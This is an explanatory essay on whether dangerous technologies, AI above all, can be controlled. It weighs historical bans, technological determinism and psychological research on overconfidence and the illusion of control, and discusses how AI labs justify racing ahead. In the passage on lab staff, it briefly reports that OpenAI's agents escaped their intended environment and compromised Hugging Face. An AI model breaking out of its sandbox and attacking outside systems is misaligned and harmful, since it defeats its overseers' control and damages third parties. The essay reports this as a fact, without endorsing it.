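# Does technology always win? Overconfidence, complacency and the record of controlling dangerous technologies

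## What the argument says and what "control" means

Historians and philosophers of technology have long asked whether people can control the technologies they invent, and a common answer is that in the long run they cannot. Andy Grove, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel from 1987 to 1998, gave that answer in May 2005, at the shareholders' meeting where he was stepping down as chairman. Tech Monitor reported that he poked fun at everything from his accent to his legacy. Grove confessed to "Moore envy" of Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, whose law observes that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and proposed a law of his own. "Technology will always win," he said, according to Techdirt's *Grove Retires, Makes Pitch For His Own Moore-Like Law*. He added that legal interference can delay a technology, but "technology will flow around legal barriers."

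Grove was at least half joking, and he offered no evidence. Other people make the same claim in earnest, about weapons, about drugs and lately above all about AI, and they often join to it a claim about human psychology. The combined argument runs roughly like this:

1. People overestimate their control over what they build.
2. Past attempts to restrict useful technologies have mostly failed.
3. Advanced technologies are harder to restrict than earlier ones.
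4. So attempts to control advanced technologies will probably fail.

*Are We Losing Control?* makes the claim about psychology in almost the same words. The essay likens technological change to Darwinian evolution, with humans merely supplying the mutations, and argues that people have much less control over the outcomes than they think.

A stock example for the claim about history comes from the Industrial Revolution, when England tried to keep its new machines from spreading abroad by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments that AI could greatly speed up economic growth, concludes that these bans did not meaningfully slow the spread. Others have looked beyond single cases. The writer Kevin Kelly counted historical bans, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind,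 wrote a book on the difficulty of containing technology.

The idea that AI is harder to restrict than older technologies rests largely on the fact that a trained AI model is a file. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that the weights of the top open models (the numbers that make up a trained system) take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. A government that deleted such a file might be unable to prove to its rivals that no copy survived. Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year on the estimates Barnett collects, so a legal limit on computing power becomes less effective over time. But Barnett also describes features that make AI easier to restrict. A small number of factories produce virtually all advanced AI chips, and a few large data centres hold most of the computing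 power. Printing presses and spinning machines were never so concentrated. Whether AI is harder to restrict therefore depends on the year and on what someone is trying to restrict.

### Four kinds of control

People use the word "control" to mean at least four different things. A society can decline to build a technology. It can build it but limit who has it. It can let many people have it but limit what they use it for. Or it can focus on operating it safely, so that it does what its operators intend and doesn't injure anyone.

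Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues for seriously considering the option of not building. If a machine might destroy humanity, one obvious response is not to build it, at least while nobody knows how dangerous it is. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) addresses a different problem, the difficulty of making a machine do what its owners intend. A thermostat easily holds its set point, but even well-trained operators can fail to control more complicated feedback systems, and a running program always departs somewhat from what its programmer could specify in advance. These failures can occur even when only the owners have the machine and they use it for its proper purpose.

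"Control" can mean restraint or containment. Restraint is a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that one could pursue. Containment is the ability to limit or shut down a technology at any stage of its development or use. A government may be able to contain a technology but never choose restraint, or it may choose restraint and then discover that it cannot contain the technology.

Nuclear weapons show that one kind of control can fail while another succeeds. Preventing their development ceased to be possible in July 1945, when the United States tested the first bomb. Limits on who has them have partly failed, though slowly, and nine states have them more than eighty years later. Limits on their use in war have held since Nagasaki. Two people may agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether humanity has controlled the bomb.

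For AI, the gap is between training a model and running it. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised processors, but a single cluster of a few processors can then run it. A government that monitored every large data centre could therefore prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, but it could do almost nothing about a copy of one that somebody had already trained. This is why Barnett wants governments to focus on preventing the training.

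One weakness of the argument is that it combines evidence about these different kinds of control. Studies of overconfidence mostly concern people judging their own skill, forecasts or influence over events, which bears chiefly on whether they can operate a technology safely. The historical cases mostly concern bans and export rules, which bear on whether a society can leave a technology unbuilt, or limit who has it and what they do with it. Someone who reasons that engineers overrate their safeguards, that people get around export bans, and that control therefore fails has changed the meaning of "control" partway through. The conclusion may still be true, but evidence about one kind of control does not automatically apply to another.

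### "Always wins" and "only delays"

Grove's law contains two claims, one much stronger than the other. The stronger claim is that technology will "always win", meaning that every useful technology gets built and spreads, whatever the local law or custom. The AI start-up Mechanize has defended something close to this in an essay. The weaker claim is that restrictions usually only delay a technology.

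A single good counterexample would refute the strong claim. It would have to be a technology that people knew how to make and that would have given somebody a real advantage, but that nobody made or that never spread. A Techdirt reader commenting on the original article suggested DAT, a digital audio tape format, which the reader said the law had "definitely destroyed". Grove's side can easily reply that listeners were soon copying digital music by other means. On that reading, the law stopped one product but not the copying it made possible. "Technology" can reasonably mean either a product or what the product does, but a person who switches from the first meaning to the second whenever a counterexample turns up is no longer making a testable claim.

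The word "useful" is also a problem. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists things that whole civilisations could have invented and did not, among them the wheel in Mesoamerica and the phonetic alphabet in China. The wheel is a weak example, because Mesoamerican potters did put wheels on small clay animals, and without oxen or horses to pull it a cart would have been much less useful than in Europe. A defender of the strong claim can say that the wheel was not useful there. That may be right, but if "useful" just means "eventually adopted", the claim is true by definition, whatever happens in the world. Testing it requires separate evidence of usefulness, such as what buyers offered to pay or what generals asked for. The same paper also makes the more general and better supported point that people often invent a technology and then leave it unused, or use it far less than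 they could, because of safety concerns, taboos or chance.

One lasting ban would not refute the weak claim, since "usually" allows exceptions. It would count against the claim if most restrictions in a sample chosen without regard to outcome had achieved their purpose for as long as they were needed. The test also needs a deadline, because without one a believer can describe every ban still in force as a delay that has not ended yet, and no observation could prove the believer wrong.

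The choice of deadline can decide whether a technology counts as controlled, as the case of Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns shows. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe described how the regime gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. By Dafoe's account, Japan went without firearms for roughly two hundred years, until American warships arrived in 1853 and made the policy untenable. Dafoe calls the choice "time limited", though it outlasted everyone who made it by several generations. The policy would count as a success under a fifty-year deadline, but not if control had to last indefinitely.

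A delay can be useful even if it is temporary. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by using more of it and by waiting. Using it is risky because the society cannot take the technology back, while waiting postpones benefits that people are impatient to have. In the model, holding back now has what economists call option value, because the society can still stop later if it learns bad news in the meantime. The size of that value depends on whether anyone learns anything during the delay. *Explosive growth from AI automation* considers whether regulators could have substantially dampened the growth effects of earlier revolutions in production, which is a more demanding standard than postponing them. It finds no compelling evidence that they could have, but concedes that the record is thin because few technologies, if any, have ever been expected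 to raise output tenfold.

### Technological determinism

The strong claim rests on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic, largely regardless of what people choose. Jedlička (2026) distinguishes two forms of this view in *Why do we need social singularity?* In the strong form, technology follows its internal logic and determines how society changes. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum still has more influence.

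Dafoe sorted determinist ideas more finely in 2015, and went through them again in the interview, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. The mildest, which he calls technological politics, is that people build their aims into physical things, as the planners of the Paris boulevards did when they made it easier for cavalry to reach rioters. Technological momentum is the inertia of systems already in place, such as American cities laid out for the car. Another idea, which Dafoe takes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, is that societies drift because technologies have unintended consequences. The most ambitious ideas are attempts to explain trends over centuries. Dafoe's own explanation is military and economic competition, which harms groups that refuse a technology their rivals have adopted.

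Historians who study single inventions tend to reject this view because they find evidence in the archives of people making decisions. Dafoe thinks both camps can be right at their own scale, and compares them to scientists studying water. Scientists who explain ripples by the wind would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who says that the Moon raises the tides.

The objection that technology has no fixed course supports the case for control less than it seems to. Zimmerman (2026), in an essay for Palladium Magazine, takes up the biologist Jerry Coyne's criticism of Kelly, who had compared technology to an evolving organism. Coyne pointed out that real evolution depends on accident and has no fixed course, which is a good reason to doubt that technology has one. But an outcome that depends on accidents is no more under anyone's control than one fixed in advance. Winner's drifting societies,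 for example, are neither determined nor in control. Zimmerman also argues that people do decide their future, because their energy and ingenuity go into whatever they build. This is true of each inventor, but most of the dispute is about whether millions of inventors, firms and governments can jointly decide to leave something alone.

### Opposite conclusions from the same premises

People draw opposite lessons from the difficulty of controlling technology. Barnett argues that governments will find AI harder to restrain each year as chips spread and methods improve, so they should act now, while the measures would still impose little burden. Techdirt's writer took Grove's law as a rebuke to those who put up legal barriers "rather than adapt to a changing world."

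The second reading has had some success in politics. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, most from the technology industry. Industry witnesses described AI as inevitable, and a senator later judged a pause unfeasible. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, in Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), finds talk of inevitability even in Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of the AI companies, and remarks on how far such talk has drifted from the view of most scholars in the field. Dotson (2015) calls the antidemocratic slant of determinism well recognised, since citizens have nothing to vote on if a technology is coming anyway. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) suggests that if human-level AI does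 become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was.

The two camps disagree mainly about which kind of control fails. Barnett expects that limits on who has a dangerous model, and on how they use it, would break down once the model existed, and so relies on not building it. Those who call AI inevitable think it is hopeless to try not to build it, which leaves them relying on safe use. Neither side can settle the matter by showing that restraint would be hard, because it could still be worth attempting. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold back a good deal in building advanced AI, but treats it as a separate and harder question which forms of restraint are feasible and desirable in practice.

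The claims about psychology and history are also logically independent of each other. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent sure that their safeguards will hold, but safeguards of that type hold only 90 per cent of the time. The engineers are badly overconfident, yet control in the sense of safe operation usually works. Now suppose officials give an export ban a 20 per cent chance of lasting, and one such ban in five does last. Their estimate is accurate, yet control in the sense of limiting who has the technology usually fails. So proving that people are overconfident would not show that control is rare, nor would a long list of failed bans show that anyone had expected them to work. Overconfidence can still do great damage even when safeguards mostly hold. The engineers expect one failure in a hundred and get ten, which may be tolerable for a consumer gadget but not for a machine whose first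 failure could kill many people.

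## The above-average effect and what it proves

Much of the case that people overestimate their control over what they build starts from the above-average effect. When psychologists ask people to compare themselves with the average person, most say they are better. This doesn't prove that people think too well of themselves, because most members of a group can rate themselves above average without anyone having reasoned badly. The effect also reverses on hard tasks, where most people think they are worse than others.

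### How psychologists measure the effect

*The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) describes four methods of measuring the effect. In the direct method, people place themselves on a scale whose midpoint stands for the average person. In the indirect method, they rate themselves and the average person on separate scales, and the researcher subtracts one rating from the other. The percentile method asks people what share of a group they are better than. The forced-choice method allows only two answers, above average or below. Of about a million students who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, in the mid-1970s, 60 per cent rated themselves above average in athletic ability, 70 per cent in leadership and 85 per cent in getting along with others. At the University of Nebraska, 94 per cent of the teaching staff thought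 they taught better than average.

The above-average effect is hardest to explain away when people rate themselves in percentiles. Most people can be above a mean if a few very low scores pull it down, but no more than half of a group can be above its median. In what may be the most cited study of the effect, from 1981, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked American and Swedish students to compare their driving with that of the others in the study by choosing one of ten bands, each covering a tenth of the group. Among the Americans, 82.5 per cent put themselves in the top 30 per cent for skill.

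Zell and colleagues pooled 124 published articles, with 291 separate samples and more than 950,000 people. The average effect was dz = 0.78. For a single scale,

dz = (average rating − midpoint) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings,

where the standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the average rating would be 4.78. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 78 per cent of people would put themselves above the midpoint. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. But the unit is the spread of people's answers, not the spread of their skill. A dz of 0.78 therefore shows that people lean strongly towards the favourable answer, and leaves open how far they are from the truth.

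The effect also varied widely around the average. It was 0.89 for personality traits such as kindness but only 0.51 for abilities. In most of its checks, the team found little sign that journals had inflated the results by printing only the striking ones, but under the harshest assumption about such bias the figure for abilities fell to 0.09. In seven samples that covered both easy and hard abilities, the effect was 1.10 for the easy ones and −0.52 for the hard ones, which means people rated themselves below average at the hard ones. Keeping a new technology safe is an ability, and probably a hard one, so the overall average is a poor guide to how people would rate themselves at it.

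The effect also varies by culture. In direct comparisons, it was 0.98 among European Americans and 0.40 among East Asians. *Overconfidence is universal?* compared four populations and found that overconfidence varied with the subject, people's knowledge of the task and the incentives. People do seem to believe their self-assessments, however. According to Zell and colleagues, those who think they are above average will bet money on it, and paying people to judge themselves accurately does not remove the bias.

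### Above average without a mistake

Zell and colleagues regard the effect as a bias with partly rational causes. The economists Benoît and Dubra argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that the ratings alone cannot show bias, because rational people could give the same ratings.

Their example is a large population of drivers in three equal groups. In a given period, a low-skilled driver has an accident with probability 4/5, a medium-skilled driver with probability 2/5, and a high-skilled driver never has one. At first nobody knows which group they belong to. Everyone then drives for one period and learns something from the result. The share of drivers who have no accident is

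1/3 × 1/5 + 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1 = 3/5.

An accident-free driver can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to find the chance of belonging to each skill group by dividing that group's part of that sum by the total. The chance of being highly skilled is 1/3 ÷ 3/5, or 5/9.

| Skill group | Chance of an accident | Driver's belief after no accident | Driver's belief after an accident |
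|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4/5 | 1/9 | 2/3 |
| Medium | 2/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| High | 0 | 5/9 | 0 |

An accident-free driver is more likely than not to be in the top third. That driver's expected accident rate is 5/9 × 0 + 1/3 × 2/5 + 1/9 × 4/5 = 2/9, well below the population average of 2/5. So the 60 per cent of drivers who have had no accidents rate themselves above average, and on the evidence they have, all of them are right to do so. One in nine of them is a bad driver who got lucky, but the expected rate of 2/9 already takes that possibility into account.

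Some answers would reveal a mistake, and Benoît and Dubra worked out which. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, state the test as follows. Suppose that a fraction y of a population believe, with probability at least q, that they are in the top x. These beliefs can be rational only if

qy ≤ x.

Rational beliefs come true, on average, as often as the people who hold them expect. If 70 per cent of a group each think they have at least an even chance of being in the top 30 per cent, then at least 35 per cent of the group should end up there, which is impossible. If only 60 per cent think so, the minimum is 30 per cent, which is possible. The drivers in the example are also exactly at the limit, since 5/9 × 3/5 = 1/3. For the top half, everyone in a group could rationally believe that they had a 50 per cent chance. So a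 study that shows only that most people think they are probably better than the median does not show that anyone is mistaken.

In Svenson's study, 82.5 per cent of the students placed themselves in the top 30 per cent, but whether they were overconfident depends on what they meant. If they meant that they were more likely than not to be in the top 30 per cent, and were right about their chances, then at least 41 per cent of all the students would be expected to be there. That is impossible, so on this reading the students were overconfident. At most 60 per cent of them could rationally have given that answer, because half of 60 per cent is 30 per cent.

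The students may instead have averaged over their possible skill levels and reported where that average would rank, in which case their answers could be entirely rational. Suppose that 17.5 per cent of drivers have a skill of 0, 52.5 per cent a skill of 50 and 30 per cent a skill of 100, and that everyone outside the worst group learns only that they are not in it. Their expected skill is about 68, which is higher than the actual skill of 70 per cent of drivers. So 82.5 per cent of drivers could honestly report an expected skill in the top 30 per cent, although each of them has only a 36 per cent chance of being in that group. The reading about odds seems more natural, but nobody can now check which the students had in mind, and they had no money at stake.

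### Bets on one's own score

Benoît, Dubra and Moore tried to remove the ambiguity with bets. They recruited volunteers through a website at Carnegie Mellon University, showed them sample questions from an easy quiz of logic and mathematics puzzles, and offered them ways to win $10. In one choice, participants could either bet that they would score in the top half or draw a poker chip with a 50 per cent chance of winning. Of the 129 people who answered every question, 74 per cent bet on themselves. This does not show overconfidence, because people who judged their chances rationally could produce any percentage on this bet.

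Two other choices could have revealed true overplacement, the mistaken belief that one is better than others. In the first, people could bet that their score was in the top 30 per cent or again take a draw with an even chance of winning. If everyone were rational, up to 60 per cent could bet on themselves, and 52 per cent did. In the second, the score had to be in the top half and the draw offered a 60 per cent chance. The limit was then 83 per cent, and 64 per cent bet on themselves. The 2009 paper therefore found no true overplacement, though Benoît and colleagues noted that they had not ruled it out.

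In a new version of the paper four years later, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) reached the opposite conclusion. They checked how the same participants had actually scored. If those who took the even bet on reaching the top 30 per cent had judged rationally, at least half of them should have got there. Only 33 per cent did, and a rational group would do that badly less than once in a hundred times. In a second experiment, 74 Carnegie Mellon students stated their chance of finishing in the top half, under a payment rule that made it in their interest to answer honestly. Since exactly half of a group can finish there, the answers should have averaged 50 per cent, or just under 52 because of a rounding rule, but they averaged 67 per cent. About a third of the students gave themselves a chance of at least 80 per cent, and only 58 per cent of these students succeeded.

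So overplacement exists, at least on easy quizzes and among people who understand what kind of quiz they face. Among other careful experiments, Benoît and colleagues list two teams that found it and two that did not. Their own reversal also shows how weak the older evidence was. In the second experiment, the students' answers passed every test of the form qy ≤ x, and the error appeared only when the researchers averaged the stated chances or compared the students' beliefs with their results. Almost none of the classic surveys allow either check.

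### Hard tasks reverse the effect

One of the two teams that found no general overplacement had already explained why the evidence is so mixed. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy pointed out that researchers had been using "overconfidence" to mean three things. Overestimation is believing that one's performance or control is greater than it is. Overplacement is wrongly believing oneself better than others. Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is right. Overestimation and overplacement usually move in opposite directions, although people had assumed that all three went together.

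Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy, some medium and some very hard. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of another randomly chosen participant. The measure of overplacement below accounts for whether a student actually did better than the other person.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
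|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, students overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than other people. On the easy ones, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than other people. Other studies fit the pattern. Beginning drivers think they are worse than average, and experienced ones think they are better. In one experiment, students gave themselves, on average, a 6 per cent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon.

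Moore and Healy's explanation does not assume that people are vain. People have imperfect information about how they did and even worse information about how others did, so they rely partly on their prior expectations, and more so when judging others. Suppose a student expects to score 5 on a quiz, but it is very hard and the student comes away thinking they scored 1. If the student gives that impression four-fifths of the weight and the prior expectation one-fifth, they estimate their own score at 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. The student knows less about everyone else, so they weight the two equally and estimate that others scored 3. If everyone actually scored 1, the student has overestimated their own score by 0.8 and wrongly believes they are 1.2 points behind. If the quiz is easy and everyone scores 9, the same weights give estimates of 8.2 for the student and 7 for others, so the student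 underestimates their own score by 0.8 but wrongly believes they are 1.2 points ahead.

The theory predicts that people will overestimate how well they can do a hard and unfamiliar task, such as operating a new technology safely, but will not think they are better at it than others. This prediction supports the claim that people overestimate their control, in the sense of safe operation, much better than Svenson's study of drivers does. But it holds only if the task is harder than people expected. If a technology turns out to be easier to manage than they expected, the theory predicts that they will underestimate their control over it.

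The largest errors in the experiment came before the students had seen any questions. They expected to score 5.36 on average, and predicted the same for the other person. On the hard quizzes this was more than four and a half points too high, and taking the quiz removed most of the error. Their reasoning was not at fault, because they could not know which quizzes would be hard. The builders of a new technology are in a similar position when they carry over expectations from older machines. They may also get less feedback than the students, who saw the correct answers every time. An engineer whose safeguards have to prevent a rare disaster gets very little evidence of whether they would, and the theory implies that a person with weak evidence will stay close to the original expectation.

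### From individuals to companies

All of this evidence is about individuals judging themselves. Hiring, meetings and public relations shape a company's view of its own carefulness, and they could either correct its members' errors or add to them. The decision to found a company probably adds to them. In an experiment by the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, players chose whether to enter a market where only the highest-ranked entrants gained. More players entered when a test of skill decided the ranking than when chance did, and the difference was much larger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would pay. Founders also volunteer for a competition in which they expect skill to pay. Even if people overrate and underrate themselves equally often, the ones who overrate themselves are more likely to start a company in order to do something better than everyone else. Benoît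 and colleagues dispute the usual interpretation of the experiment, because the entrants still made money on average.

Employees can overrate their employer without being vain. Zell and colleagues note that people rate their partners, their children and even randomly chosen strangers above average, apparently because any particular person looks better than an abstract "average person". Someone who works at an AI laboratory knows its safety researchers by name but may know a rival's mainly from news reports of the rival's failures.

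A direct test would be to have staff at several laboratories rate their own employer and its competitors on the same scale. The closest surveys cover other topics, and their results do not suggest much self-satisfaction. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Nearly a quarter thought their company overstated what its AI could do. A marketing firm's survey is weak evidence, but it agrees with a government-commissioned report that *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes.

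Some senior staff at AI companies talk much as Moore and Healy would predict of people facing a hard task. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Neither claimed that their own company had the problem under control, but they could still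 be too optimistic. Moore and Healy's students knew they had done badly on the hard quizzes, yet on average they guessed twice their real score.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On these grades, a company near the top is correct to consider itself safer than most of its rivals. But the panel also graded what it called existential safety, which includes each company's strategy for preventing catastrophe from highly advanced systems, and there the highest grade was a D+ and six of the nine companies failed. The best company can therefore be right about its rank and still be far from able to operate such a system safely.

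Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. It said it is also risky for a handful of companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Zell and colleagues found that the above-average effect is stronger for vague qualities, presumably because people define them in ways that suit themselves. "Safe" is a vague term, so Mistral's objection could reflect a self-serving definition or an honest disagreement about what the word means.

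When companies mean the same thing by "safe", the rule qy ≤ x limits how many of them can rationally rate themselves highly. The safest of nine developers is in the top ninth, so at most two of the nine can rationally give themselves even odds of being the safest. If three did, the group would be overconfident, though we couldn't tell from the rule which developers were.

### "Better us than a less careful rival"

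A company that considers itself unusually careful can argue for building a technology it fears. Somebody will soon build advanced AI anyway, the argument goes, and if the company stops, the lead will pass to a rival that takes fewer precautions, so the world is safer if the company stays in front. Anthropic is the obvious example, since Fortune says it has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with AI safety.

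This reasoning is rational if the facts are right. A bus company with good brakes does its passengers no favour by giving up a route to a company with bad ones. The argument also explains behaviour that might otherwise look hypocritical. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. A company that sincerely believed its rivals were more reckless would set the same condition, because stopping alone would give them the lead.

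A company that was fooling itself, or that just wanted to keep going, would also claim to be more careful than its rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached a danger line. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute took the less charitable view and called this a "moving goalpost". A company would provide more telling evidence by saying in advance what would convince it that a rival was more careful, and what it would then do.

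The blogger Nielsen makes the critics' point as a joke in *How AI Labs Proliferate*. There are fourteen competing labs, a group of people decide that none of them can be trusted and that they must build superintelligence themselves, and soon there are fifteen. A new lab can raise the total risk even if its founders really are the most careful. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if the existing leader builds advanced AI first and 10 per cent if the newcomer does. The newcomer has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, but the extra competition makes the leader hurry, which raises the leader's risk to 26 per cent. The total risk is then 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 26, or about 21 per cent, slightly more than if the newcomer had stayed out. These numbers are invented, and a smaller effect on the leader would reverse the result. The result depends on how rivals respond, which founders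 cannot determine by estimating how careful they are themselves.

Another criticism accepts that a company may be safer than its rivals but rejects the choice between never proceeding and charging ahead. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the estimate that AI has a 10 to 25 per cent chance of being catastrophic for civilisation. It argues that even if the danger is no greater than that, people should be scrambling for a third option. A company that compares itself only with its worst rival will look good and may never ask whether all of them could stop. Comparing companies is also much easier than estimating the danger. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that at a New York City Council hearing on the subject in October 2026,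 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was.

Self-interest makes the argument harder to judge from outside. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the same website, imagines an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger but reasons that someone will destroy the world anyway, and that taking the job at least brings a six- or seven-figure salary. The critics themselves think this kind of explanation is somewhat overdone. Still, people would be tempted to hold a well-paid belief whether or not it was true. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) observes that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it, and this temptation may be part of the reason.

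Governments can make the same argument about rival countries, though the psychological evidence applies to them only indirectly. Voters do seem to favour their own side. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey in which the American public rated the US military among the actors it most trusted to develop and use AI in the public interest, while AI researchers placed relatively little trust in militaries. But specialists inside a state may be more sceptical. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of US national security leaders, respondents had little confidence in current or proposed measures to constrain AI. Some 61 per cent judged that the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the threshold they would set for pushing to maintain American leadership. The belief that a rival's safeguards would be worse can be enough to keep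 a state building AI, even if it does not overrate its own.

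## The illusion of control and overly precise risk estimates

A company can be right about how it compares with its rivals and still overestimate its control over its technology, a mistake psychologists call the illusion of control. Most of the evidence for this illusion comes from lotteries and other games of chance, where players have no influence. Later experiments have weakened some of that evidence and suggest that people with a lot of control tend to underestimate it. There is better evidence that people are too sure of their numerical estimates, including estimates of risk.

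### Langer's lottery tickets

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion in *The Illusion of Control* (1975) and defined it as expecting to succeed more often than the odds justify. She predicted that people would make this mistake when competition, choice, familiarity or active involvement made a game of chance resemble a game of skill. In one study, people cut cards against an opponent who seemed either confident or nervous, though the opponent's manner could not affect the cards.

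Her lottery studies became the best known, and *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes two of them. In one, office workers bought $1 tickets, each a card with a picture of a football player. 27 workers picked their own card, and the experimenter handed a card to the other 26. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Workers who had picked their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. In the other study, some people learned the three numbers on their ticket over several days, while others learned them all at once. The experimenter then offered to swap the ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Among those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64 per cent kept their ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

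In 1996 Presson and Benassi pooled 53 experiments on the illusion of control from 29 articles. The AI researcher Andrew Critch later cited their review in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, a list of biases that could mislead AI developers. Another meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). If scores follow a bell curve, about 73 per cent of people in the conditions meant to produce the illusion would score above the comparison group's average.

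But a pooled average has the same faults as the experiments that go into it. The price someone asks for a ticket doesn't directly measure how likely they think it is to win. Langer's office workers may have asked for more because they liked the football player they had picked, or because they dreaded selling a ticket they had chosen and then seeing it win.

### Whether choosing creates the illusion

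Other psychologists had trouble repeating Langer's result. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a blog post, describes four experiments from 1995 in which Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber failed to repeat it. According to Clark and Wohl, Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec also had difficulty repeating it with coin tosses and dice. But when the team asked experienced gamblers to think aloud while they played a slot machine or roulette, most of the thoughts they voiced were irrational or mistaken.

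In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) reported 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first, people either chose lottery numbers or received random ones, then rated their chance of winning from 1 to 9. Those who chose gave an average rating of 5.49, and the others gave 5.45. Eight more experiments, with lotteries and with chocolates that looked identical, also found no effect of choosing.

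The measures might have been too blunt, so the team tested one of them. When every number had the same 35 per cent chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents of a 50-cent bonus. When the chances ranged from 10 to 60 per cent, so that choosing gave a real advantage, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers bet 20. The measure could therefore detect control when people had it.

A difference did appear when the team asked people to state probabilities. One of three identical boxes held a $1 prize. People who chose a box gave it a 35.6 per cent chance on average, while people who received a random box gave theirs 32.1 per cent. This looks like an illusion of control, but it can also arise if some people favour a particular box from the start. Suppose a quarter of them think one box has a 50 per cent chance and the other two 25 per cent each, while everyone else thinks the boxes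 are equal. The choosers take their favourites, so their average estimate is

1/4 × 50 + 3/4 × 33.3 = 37.5 per cent.

People with random boxes average 33.3 per cent. The gap appears even though choosing has changed nobody's mind.

The last two experiments tested this explanation by asking some people for their estimates before anyone picked a box. A third of them in one experiment, and 26 per cent in the other, already gave the boxes unequal chances. People who answered after choosing gave their favourite box no better odds than people who answered beforehand. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the final experiment with 3,064 participants. Of the people who chose a box, 22.0 per cent gave unequal estimates, compared with 22.2 per cent of those who received one and 20.7 per cent of those who answered first. Superstitious people were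 more likely to give unequal estimates.

So choosing probably doesn't create the illusion by itself. But Klusowski and colleagues didn't test competition, familiarity or active involvement, and all three are present when an engineering team races a rival to finish a machine it has worked on for years. Clark and Wohl also defend part of Langer's idea. People choose family birthdays as lottery numbers because they already think those numbers are special, and that belief is mistaken whether or not the choice strengthens it.

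Choosing the option with the best test result can also make careful engineers too optimistic. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90 per cent of attacks, but imperfect tests give them scores of 85, 90 and 95 per cent. Engineers who install the one that scored 95 will expect half as many failures as they get. Klusowski and colleagues cite experiments by Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova in which people chose the options they had already overestimated.

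### When people do have control

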